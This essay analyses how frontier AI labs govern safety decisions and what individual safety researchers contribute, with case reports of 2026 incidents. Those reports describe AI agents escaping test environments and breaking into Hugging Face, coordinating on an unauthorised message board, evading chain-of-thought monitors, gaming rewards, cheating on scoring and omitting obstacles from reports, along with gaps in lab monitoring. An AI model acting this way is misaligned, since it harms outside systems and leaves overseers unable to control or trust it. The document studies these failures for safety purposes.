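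Openness and good reasons don't rule out a gradual loosening of safety standards. Anthropic published its lapses, and it had a good reason to lengthen the interval between tests, because the shorter one had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. But NASA's engineers also recorded the damaged seals on the space shuttle and gave reasons for accepting them. Better evidence that standards aren't loosening would be rules that sometimes become stricter after a lapse, even when this delays a model.

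### Who decides at Anthropic

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 sets out how the company decides whether its models are safe enough. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could help amateurs make a biological weapon. In-house experts assess the danger and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues then criticise. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or release.

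Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the danger anyway. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, and it gives the evaluator no power to delay a release.

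Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model, so a release doesn't necessarily have to wait for one. The main safeguard between reports is the officer's duty to approve relevant development and deployment decisions. For a much more capable model, Anthropic also promises to publish a separate risk analysis.

Employees who think the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously, and at least one person who can receive reports must be an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report from retaliation and to update the board on the reports every quarter. That is much more than most of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had. But the channel covers only breaches of the policy, so an evaluator who thinks a permitted release is a mistake still has to persuade others. At least 200 employees can read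 the full Risk Report, which should make it harder for leaders to ignore an inconvenient finding.

Safety staff at Anthropic could once cite a stronger rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge.

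Two narrower promises to delay replaced it, and both apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Under the first, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second, if all the competitors with such models have strong protections, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. The company clarified in April that it may also pause in other circumstances, but it has not promised to.

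Anthropic's reason is the collective action problem from the race models. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a good argument in Polborn's model, where the danger depends on the most reckless lab. It is weaker if a believable promise to slow down would lead rivals to slow down too, as UChicago Harris suggests can happen, because dropping the promise then gives up some of that influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

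The change also affects evaluators inside the lab. Under the old pledge, an evaluator had to show that a model had reached a threshold and that the required protections were missing. Now the evaluator may also have to convince the chief executive that waiting is worth losing ground to competitors. The old pledge put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead, although it was never an absolute guarantee because the company could rewrite it.

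### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's executives also make the final decisions, with advice from staff. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, test results go to a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, this group can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

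*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It scores OpenAI's procedure for release decisions at 75 percent for clarity. A clear procedure is useful because everyone knows whom to persuade, but it can still lead to a reckless release.

A committee of OpenAI's board oversees launch decisions. Peters, a reporter at The Verge, wrote in 2024 that the committee has the authority to delay launches over safety concerns. This means it can overrule a chief executive who wants to go ahead. However, company leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. If they play down a finding, the committee may never learn of it in full unless staff can contact its members directly.

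OpenAI began to rewrite the framework in August 2026, after its agents had broken into outside systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent extra compute. The leaders who decide on safety therefore also have to give up considerable compute for it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that labs be required to document a frontier model's safety before continuing to train it by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice.

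According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November a model needed one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. This is close to what Ali and colleagues' interviewees wanted, because staff can raise concerns before a launch date is set. The wording on oversight is weak because the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open whether they have to be.

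Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, is less specific about who decides. It defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. If a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The model can go on general release only after an "appropriate" corporate governance body finds the argument adequate. The February 2025 version gave examples of such bodies, including the AGI Safety Council, but didn't make clear who could overrule them. It also warned that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

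| Lab | Who assesses the danger | Who decides | Who could overrule a decision to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In-house experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, in cases that need their approval |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, using staff's test results | Chief executive or a designee | Board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Unclear |

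None of these documents gives the person who finds a problem a right comparable to the sailor's right to stop the planes. Delays are still possible without one. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 under a system in which safety staff only advise. Formal authority matters most when leaders disagree with their safety staff, and outsiders rarely hear about such disagreements unless someone resigns or leaks a document.

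## Case reports: dissolved safety teams and the incidents of 2026

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that worked on the long-term risks or effects of advanced AI. Critics often cite the closures as proof that the company cares less about safety than it used to, while OpenAI has mostly described them as reorganisations. How much each closure reduced safety work, if at all, depends on what the team's members did next and whether others took over its work.

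| Team | Its job | Closed | Reason given | Where the people went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI much smarter than people | May 2024, after ten months | OpenAI would spread the work across its research teams | Co-leader Jan Leike joined Anthropic and co-leader Ilya Sutskever founded a new lab; others stayed |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 | Its head was leaving | Its head, Miles Brundage, went into independent policy research; others joined other teams |
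| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | February 2026 | Routine reorganisation | Its head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist"; others joined other teams |

### The team with the compute pledge

Superalignment is the most serious of the three cases, because OpenAI had publicly promised the work 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, over four years. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to 20 percent.

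Part of the dispute may be about what OpenAI had promised. If the company had 100 units of compute in July 2023, the pledge was worth 20 units, and an even schedule would have released 5 of them in the first year. If the company's total had doubled to 200 by the end of that year, those 5 units would have been 2.5 percent of it. A team on that schedule would have felt short of compute while getting what the wording allowed. This reading is generous to OpenAI, since Fortune's sources described refused requests as well as a small total. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would settle the dispute.

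A shortage of chips limits even excellent researchers. If a team has compute for only eight large experiments at a time, hiring ten more people won't let it run a ninth. People and chips therefore combine roughly by the weakest-link rule, although the research itself seems to follow the best-shot rule.

The effect of the closure depends on the rule. Under total effort, little is lost if the members continue the same work elsewhere in the company. But many apparently didn't, since OpenAI's AGI safety staff roughly halved during 2024 by Daniel Kokotajlo's count. Under best shot, losing the strongest researchers matters far more than the number who left. That loss matters less for the industry than for OpenAI, because Leike went on to lead alignment research at Anthropic, and any lab can use what he publishes there.

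Nobody has measured how the closure affected the safety of OpenAI's models. OpenAI published slightly fewer safety papers the following year, but the drop is too small to indicate what the effect was.

### Two teams without a laboratory

Brundage wrote in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, that the world wasn't either, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. His account is therefore less of an accusation than critics sometimes suggest, but it is still concerning that OpenAI closed its readiness team when its leaders probably agreed that the company wasn't ready.

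A readiness team is useful mainly because it looks for what other teams have missed. If its members join those teams, the company still has the same number of people thinking about risk, so nothing changes if safety depends on total effort. But it may no longer have anyone whose job is to find the weakest link. This loss would be hard to see in a headcount and would become visible only when something went wrong in an area that no team covered.

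The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is weaker evidence than the team's name suggests, because its job was mostly communication, not research on how to align models. Platformer, the newsletter that reported the closure, put the team at six or seven people. Closing it probably had little direct effect on how safe OpenAI's models were, so counting it as a third dissolved safety team exaggerates its importance.

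When the security breach happened in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had working monitors but hadn't switched them on where they were needed. The earlier closures don't seem to have caused the breach, because OpenAI still had the research it needed to catch its agents misbehaving.

### Three warnings before a breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack. The AI agents taking the test left their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it describe what staff knew beforehand.

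| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July 5 response did not know of the board |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and found the message board | They advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | They shut the service down and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on July 7 |
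| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity | They stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

Noticing a problem is best-shot work, because one observant team is enough. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board about six weeks before the break-in, and on-call staff found it again two weeks before the break-in, so more people watching would have added little. But a warning also has to reach someone who understands it and can stop the test, and every step in that process has to work. The weak step was between the people who had seen the message board and those running the response in July.

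The advice of June 27 looks like a bad mistake in hindsight. It may have seemed reasonable at the time, because a hacking test is supposed to produce attacks, and staff who see them all week could assume another was part of the test. Diane Vaughan described much the same thing among space shuttle engineers who got used to damaged seals.

OpenAI is now writing down which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams have to respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. This suggests that staff didn't have clear answers to those questions in June. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule will interrupt some harmless work, and it will be tested when a false alarm delays an important training run.

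### Several barriers with the same gap

OpenAI's monitors read an AI agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Before the breach, they covered many training runs and most of the company's internal coding, but not the hacking tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This claim makes the monitors look a little better than they are, because OpenAI improved them after the breach, using what it had learned about the behaviour they needed to catch.

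For the tests, OpenAI also left off most of the instructions and filters that it puts around the models it sells, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. In a later experiment, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the standard ChatGPT set-up.

Two aggregation rules fit here, at different levels. Across the lab, safety depended on the weakest link, because good monitoring of coding work did not protect an unmonitored test. Within the test, the barriers worked as layers, and either better-behaved agents or a sealed environment alone might have prevented the breach. CyberScoop, a security news site, reports OpenAI's conclusion that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The layers were missing together because OpenAI treated internal tests as needing less protection than public products.

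Total effort explains the least. OpenAI says it moved staff to security, safety and alignment work after the breach, but doesn't say how many. If they had all joined the teams that monitored coding, the hacking tests would have been as exposed as before.

### What the outside reviewers could see

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, the company that had the accident, though it did invite outsiders in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

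The review's main limit was the period it covered. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from July 7 to 13. They could therefore study how the agents behaved, but not the sighting in May, the advice of June 27 or the response of July 5. Those earlier events matter most for judging how OpenAI's staff and managers performed, and the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

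OpenAI's account has some credibility because the company disclosed facts that made it look bad, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them. But the technical report focuses on technical lessons, and OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants labs to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the labs' own investigations.

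Even a perfect investigation of this breach would give a distorted picture of the lab, because people investigate failures. If staff received 200 warnings a year and handled 99 percent of them well, the two they mishandled would get heavy news coverage, while the other 198 would leave almost no public trace. The breach shows that OpenAI's chain of escalation could fail three times in a row, but not how often it works.

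### A large security effort that missed the tests

Anthropic had made a serious effort to improve its security before its own models escaped. In early April 2026, its security team took charge of a company-wide project to strengthen defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that about 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

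In March, Parmy Olson published an estimate of 119 safety staff at Anthropic. A month later, the lab temporarily moved more people than that into protective work, and a count of permanent safety roles would have left out nearly all of them.

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests in an environment run by an outside organisation, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the correct configuration of that environment. In its spring project, it had overlooked evaluations, especially external ones. Staff watched some high-risk tests live but otherwise mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

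The three incidents are the clearest weakest-link case of the year. The 150 engineers usefully closed many unneeded routes into Anthropic's own systems, but that work could not fix a setting on someone else's computers. The engineers were transferred before the incidents, which shows that a lab can move a great many people in advance and still leave a gap where nobody has been told to look.

Anthropic's response deals mostly with who checks what. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside organisations. It also asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is closed, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and have a live monitor that can end the exercise. Outside testers are still responsible for the day-to-day checking. Anthropic's post doesn't describe how it will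 make sure they do it, and without inspection the lab would again depend on testers being careful.

### When the weak link works for someone else

The post does not name the organisation whose environment was open. Irregular, a security firm that does this kind of work, has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face breach. This is too little information to tell who should have checked what, or whether Irregular made a mistake.

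A contractor matters to the theory regardless of who was at fault. If one firm tests models for three labs with the same set-up, a single error can expose all three. The labs would then share a weakest link, even if their teams look separate. But a firm that learns from an error can also correct it for every client at once. None of the staff counts in circulation includes the people at such firms.

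The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. In this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so checking that the environment was closed would have made no difference. They instead needed a reliable way to notice that the model had left its assigned targets and to stop it. Neither adding up every organisation's effort nor finding the least careful person would reveal that need.

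### What better training environments may have prevented

AI models learn partly by practising in training environments, and a faulty environment can teach a model to cheat. By the spring, Anthropic's staff were producing environments faster than reviewers could check them. In April, the company froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and took more than 10 percent of the environments out of use until they were repaired.

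A freeze on building new environments can help reviewers catch up. For example, if staff build 100 environments a week and reviewers can check 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week. A four-week freeze lets reviewers check 320, which clears sixteen weeks of accumulated backlog. The backlog starts growing again once building resumes at the old rate, so the lab also needs faster reviews or slower building.

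This work is closest to total effort, since each repaired environment removes one source of bad behavior. But it also depended partly on its weakest step. Anthropic found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

Anthropic then tried to find out what would have happened without the repairs, which labs almost never do. Its researchers trained a model on 80 environments where they knew cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model attacked systems outside its test and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the same simulations.

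The comparison supports Anthropic's belief that its quality control prevented worse incidents, but it probably exaggerates the benefit. The test model was trained in environments chosen for their faults, whereas only a little over a tenth of the real ones had been flagged. Anthropic also used its own simulations, in which another language model simulated the computers under attack. The result is still better evidence than a year without accidents would be, because it compares two kinds of training directly.

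### Findings that stopped the work

Sometimes staff find a problem and the lab changes its plans. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was gaming its rewards, and discarded three days of training to resume from an earlier version. Three days is a small loss, but Anthropic acted before any harm occurred, and no outsider forced it to.

OpenAI's first pauses in the summer were much longer and came after the harm. OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face breach it paused runs of its frontier models that could execute code in its research clusters, and that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold while smaller ones continued. It restarted the largest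 run on August 28.

These pauses show that OpenAI's leaders would accept a real delay. They don't show that a warning from staff is enough to cause one, since the warnings in May and June didn't. Anthropic was also pausing some of its higher-risk training that summer. Fudenberg and Koh expect joint slowdowns to be easier to sustain than solitary ones, because each rival loses less ground when both slow down at about the same time.

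The pause in September is better evidence. On September 20, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI made repairs and tightened limits on internet access.

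OpenAI responded much more strongly than it had in June, even though the warning was smaller. The new rules may explain the change, but by September the company was also under intense public scrutiny, and ignoring another escape would have been far more damaging than ignoring the first. If the rules are responsible, OpenAI should keep pausing after public attention has moved on.

OpenAI's account of its repairs is carefully limited. According to the statement that ANI quotes, the tests found no way for agents to get online that was both simple to use and hidden from the monitors. A route that took more skill, or one that the monitors would detect, could still exist. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found weaknesses during an earlier pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's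 actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

That weakness matters because OpenAI now relies on monitoring more than on any other layer of protection. If a single flaw can make monitoring fail across many tests, wider coverage gives less protection than one would expect from the number of monitored tests.

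### Who brings the next finding

Around the time training resumed, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He says the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong.

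OpenAI says the three AI safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It denies that their safety concerns influenced the decision (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Neither side has published detailed evidence, so outsiders can't judge who is right.

The firings may affect safety even if OpenAI's account is true. Under total effort, losing three people from a company's whole safety staff is a small loss. But the chain that failed before the breach depended on people passing on awkward information, and Korbak worked at the point where that information left the company. If colleagues now hesitate before talking to an outside evaluator, everyone later in the chain has less information. The researchers say the firings have made former colleagues hesitate in this way. OpenAI says it remains committed to outside evaluation.

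### The release that OpenAI held back

In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the kind of work it had done.

A lab can deliberately make its safety a weakest-link problem by requiring a model to pass every test before release. A single failure then blocks the release, however well the model does on the other tests. Finding a fault can be a best-shot problem, because one skilled tester may discover it. But leaders are more likely to believe the finding if many testers have seen the same behaviour in different settings, which is closer to total effort.

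The decision seems to be a real case of internal testing delaying a product. But OpenAI probably gave up less than it would have in a delay made only for safety. Customers don't want an agent that goes beyond its instructions and then gives a poor account of what it did, so the fault made the product worse as well as more dangerous. A flaw that customers would never notice would be a harder test of whether OpenAI's leaders listen to their safety staff.

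OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, less than two months later and a few days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's published test results. The new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

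The first of those two results is uncomfortably similar to one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It does not prove that OpenAI released a model with the same fault, because the quoted results compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, not with the shelved model. GPT-6.2 Astra may report its work much better than GPT-6.1 Astra did, but still worse than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had.

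## What one researcher adds

A researcher's contribution to a lab's safety is the difference between how safe the lab is with them and how safe it would be with whoever would otherwise hold the post. The testers whose results held back GPT-6.1 Astra may have added nothing as individuals, if others in their jobs would have found the same faults.

Suppose a lab relies on five checks of quality 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and hires someone to take over the weakest. The new hire would raise its quality to 0.9, while the next-best candidate would have raised it to 0.7.

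| Rule | Last check stays at 0.4 | Next-best candidate | New hire | What the hire adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Weakest link | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Best shot | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The hire's contribution should be measured against the other candidate. Measuring it against an empty post would overstate it, giving 0.5 under total effort and 0.4 under weakest link. Under weakest link, only half of the hire's advantage over the other candidate counts, because two other checks remain at 0.8. The manager's choice of task can matter more than the choice of candidate, since the hire would add nothing if assigned to one of those two checks while the last check stayed at 0.4.

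The numbers could also be probabilities. Suppose the checks fail independently. If a release is safe only when all five work, the chance that it is safe is 36 percent with the other candidate and 47 percent with the hire. If one working check is enough, the hire makes little difference, lowering the chance that all five fail from 0.012 to 0.004 percent.

These figures cover a single lab. The rejected candidate may go to a rival with the same gap, in which case the first lab's gain is roughly the rival's loss. The figures also measure safety capacity rather than outcomes. Leaders may ignore what the hire finds or use the added capacity to speed up development.

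### Reasons to join a lab

Access is the most concrete reason a safety researcher might add more inside a lab than outside. Lab staff can study unreleased models with far more compute, and their managers have to convince the people building the next model that the work is useful, whereas an outsider has to hope those people read the paper. But *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, whose author was about to join a lab's safety team, says that labs got most of their promising safety ideas from outside. One is AI control, the study of how to prevent harm even from a model that tries to cause it, which Redwood Research pioneered. Someone who tests unreleased models needs access, while a theorist may not. One could estimate the value of access by comparing how quickly methods developed inside and outside labs reach released models.

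The same essay reports that far more people want these jobs than labs can hire, so the next-best candidate may be nearly as good. A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* expects the replacement to be less skilled and less motivated by safety. The point about motivation is more convincing, because an interviewer can test skill but can't easily tell who will keep looking for problems after a reassuring result. Labs could check this by comparing how many serious faults their first-choice hires find with how many are found by people hired after the first choice turned down the offer.

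Staff also influence one another. The commenter thinks a worried engineer is harder to dismiss than a safety researcher, whose job is to worry. Employees can be powerful as a group, as in 2023, when their support helped Sam Altman return as OpenAI's chief executive after the board had removed him. But new recruits tend to drift towards their colleagues' views, and their shares give them a stake in the lab's success. In 2024 many safety-focused staff, some very senior, left OpenAI after losing confidence in its leaders. A survey that asked recruits the same questions before they joined and two years later, including those who had since left, would help show who persuades whom.

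Ellen objects to treating the decision as an individual one, arguing that if career advisers stopped recommending lab jobs, a whole community would show that it no longer condones the race. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists such jobs, replied that working at a lab can be the best step for some of its readers.

A boycott would also be hard to sustain, because the better it worked, the more reason each member would have to break it. If it lowered the quality of the next-best candidate from 0.7 to 0.5, the hire in the example would add 0.3 under weakest link, three times as much as before. A boycott makes sense only if sending a public signal or slowing the lab is worth more than the safety work the lab would lose.

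### Reasons to stay away

Even a tiny reduction in a huge risk can be worth a career. Some critics argue that one more researcher can't noticeably change the odds of a catastrophe, because labs spend most of their resources on making models more powerful, the most reckless lab sets the pace, and nobody who joins now will gain enough influence to slow it down. They may be right, but suppose the 373 safety staff in Glass.ai's estimate together lower the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Each of them then lowers it by an average of about 1 in 37,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that is equivalent to saving more than 200,000 lives on average.

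The same arithmetic can count against joining. If the researcher's work helped the lab go faster and raised the risk by 1 in 20,000, they would do more harm than good. Whether the effect is positive therefore matters more than how small it is. Much safety research also makes models more useful, so the best evidence would be whether particular results led labs to be more careful or just to release sooner.

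Ellen also accuses labs of safety-washing, meaning they use safety research to look responsible, which helps them recruit idealists, lobby politicians and reassure customers. The commenter replies that safety-washing would continue without any one researcher, though slightly less effectively. Safety staff also don't always make their employer look good. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

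Researchers could test part of Ellen's accusation by showing officials or customers two descriptions of a lab that give the same test results but differ in whether they mention a large safety team. If people trusted the lab much more when the team was mentioned, safety staff would be improving its image regardless of what they achieved.

A newer objection, from 2026, is that safety work often replaces work labs would have paid for anyway. Labs have commercial reasons to stop their models from attacking strangers' computers, so they may spend less on this if someone else does part of the work. Fewer visible accidents may also reduce pressure for regulation. OpenAI's extra monitoring after the Hugging Face breach fits this objection. Anthropic's actions fit it less well, because the company moved about 150 engineers into protective work before it discovered its own incidents.

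This objection applies more to donors than to staff. A grant for work that a lab was about to do saves the lab money, but a researcher who fills a paid post leaves its budget unchanged. It also matters whether the researcher wants to solve the problem or only to improve a score. Allowing accidents in the hope of regulation would be dangerous, and the lab might simply fix whatever became visible. To test the objection properly, outsiders would need to know whether labs cut their own spending in areas where outside funding grew, but labs don't publish the budgets that would show this.

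Another argument from 2026 is that safety research slows down only the labs that use it. If a new test takes two weeks, a cautious lab that releases four models a year loses eight weeks a year to a reckless one that skips the test. Over time, the reckless labs may build the most powerful models.

But some safety research saves time. A method that halves the length of a test speeds up only the labs that run the test. In the extended version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, such a method made the winner safer when the leading lab had it. Reckless labs also adopt safety methods that improve their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, spread through the industry partly because it made chatbots more useful. A record of which labs adopted each published method, and how many days it added to their schedules, would settle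 much of this dispute.

### When the replacement is an AI agent

The next-best candidate for some safety jobs may soon be an AI agent. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten common faults in small AI models, including deception, hallucination and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, check its scores on three to five benchmarks and try again.

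The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on benchmarks they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each one.

Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had no chance to test and improve their ideas. The agents' best method was also the best of roughly 150, while people submitted about four ideas per fault. If every idea, human or not, were equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, the best of 150 would average 0.99 and the best of four 0.80. The result is therefore compatible with people's ideas being as good, on average, as the agents'.

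But the agents' ideas are much cheaper. An agent costs about $4 an hour, so five of them working for 48 hours cost $960 plus the cost of the chips they train on. A researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for one eight-hour day. Human guidance didn't seem to help the agents either, since 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't.

Chen and colleagues are a little generous in saying that the methods largely preserved the models' general abilities. Scores on an instruction-following test fell in all ten cases, and in five by 9.5 to 12 points. Each fall was within the margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten.

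The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The comparison probably overstates how well Sonnet 5 did, because it was optimising for that score.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already reported that agents outperformed people on a more open problem, training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. They say a shortage of human researchers is holding back alignment. If such results hold up, the ability to propose and tune fixes for well-measured faults will be much less scarce.

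People who can build good benchmarks will be in greater demand, because agents need a benchmark to aim at. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 model answers by hand. Labs also need people to notice faults that nobody has measured and to make sure that agents don't cheat. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agents had re-run the same model to get a lucky score, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

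In the five-check example, if an agent could run the last check at 0.8, the hire would add nothing under weakest link. But if agents raised the other four checks to 0.95 and couldn't do the last one, the hire would add 0.2, twice as much as before. The last check might be persuading a chief executive to delay a launch, which a respected colleague can probably still do better than an agent.

### Staff who sign

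Researchers can also try to change the conditions their labs work under. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of several labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter's signers asked only for the means to slow AI down later, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports a stronger request, that the government slow AI down.

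A snapshot of the list from that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, and Fortune reported more than 1,200 the next day. In 2024, only 13 current and former employees signed a letter against the labs' confidentiality agreements, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill.

Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, so the numbers don't show that staff were pushing reluctant leaders. Their signatures made signing much safer for everyone below them, but 267 of the first day's signers still stayed anonymous. Some may have feared for their jobs, while others may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

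John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another lab, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. A public list of names could change what labs expect of each other without revealing new facts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a change can be enough to cause a joint slowdown. A single researcher's name adds very little to such a list, though a chief executive's may add a lot.

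OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea of pacing AI. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Over the next two months, OpenAI announced its two-week training pause, Dario Amodei called for pacing the frontier, and six companies signed the White House accord.

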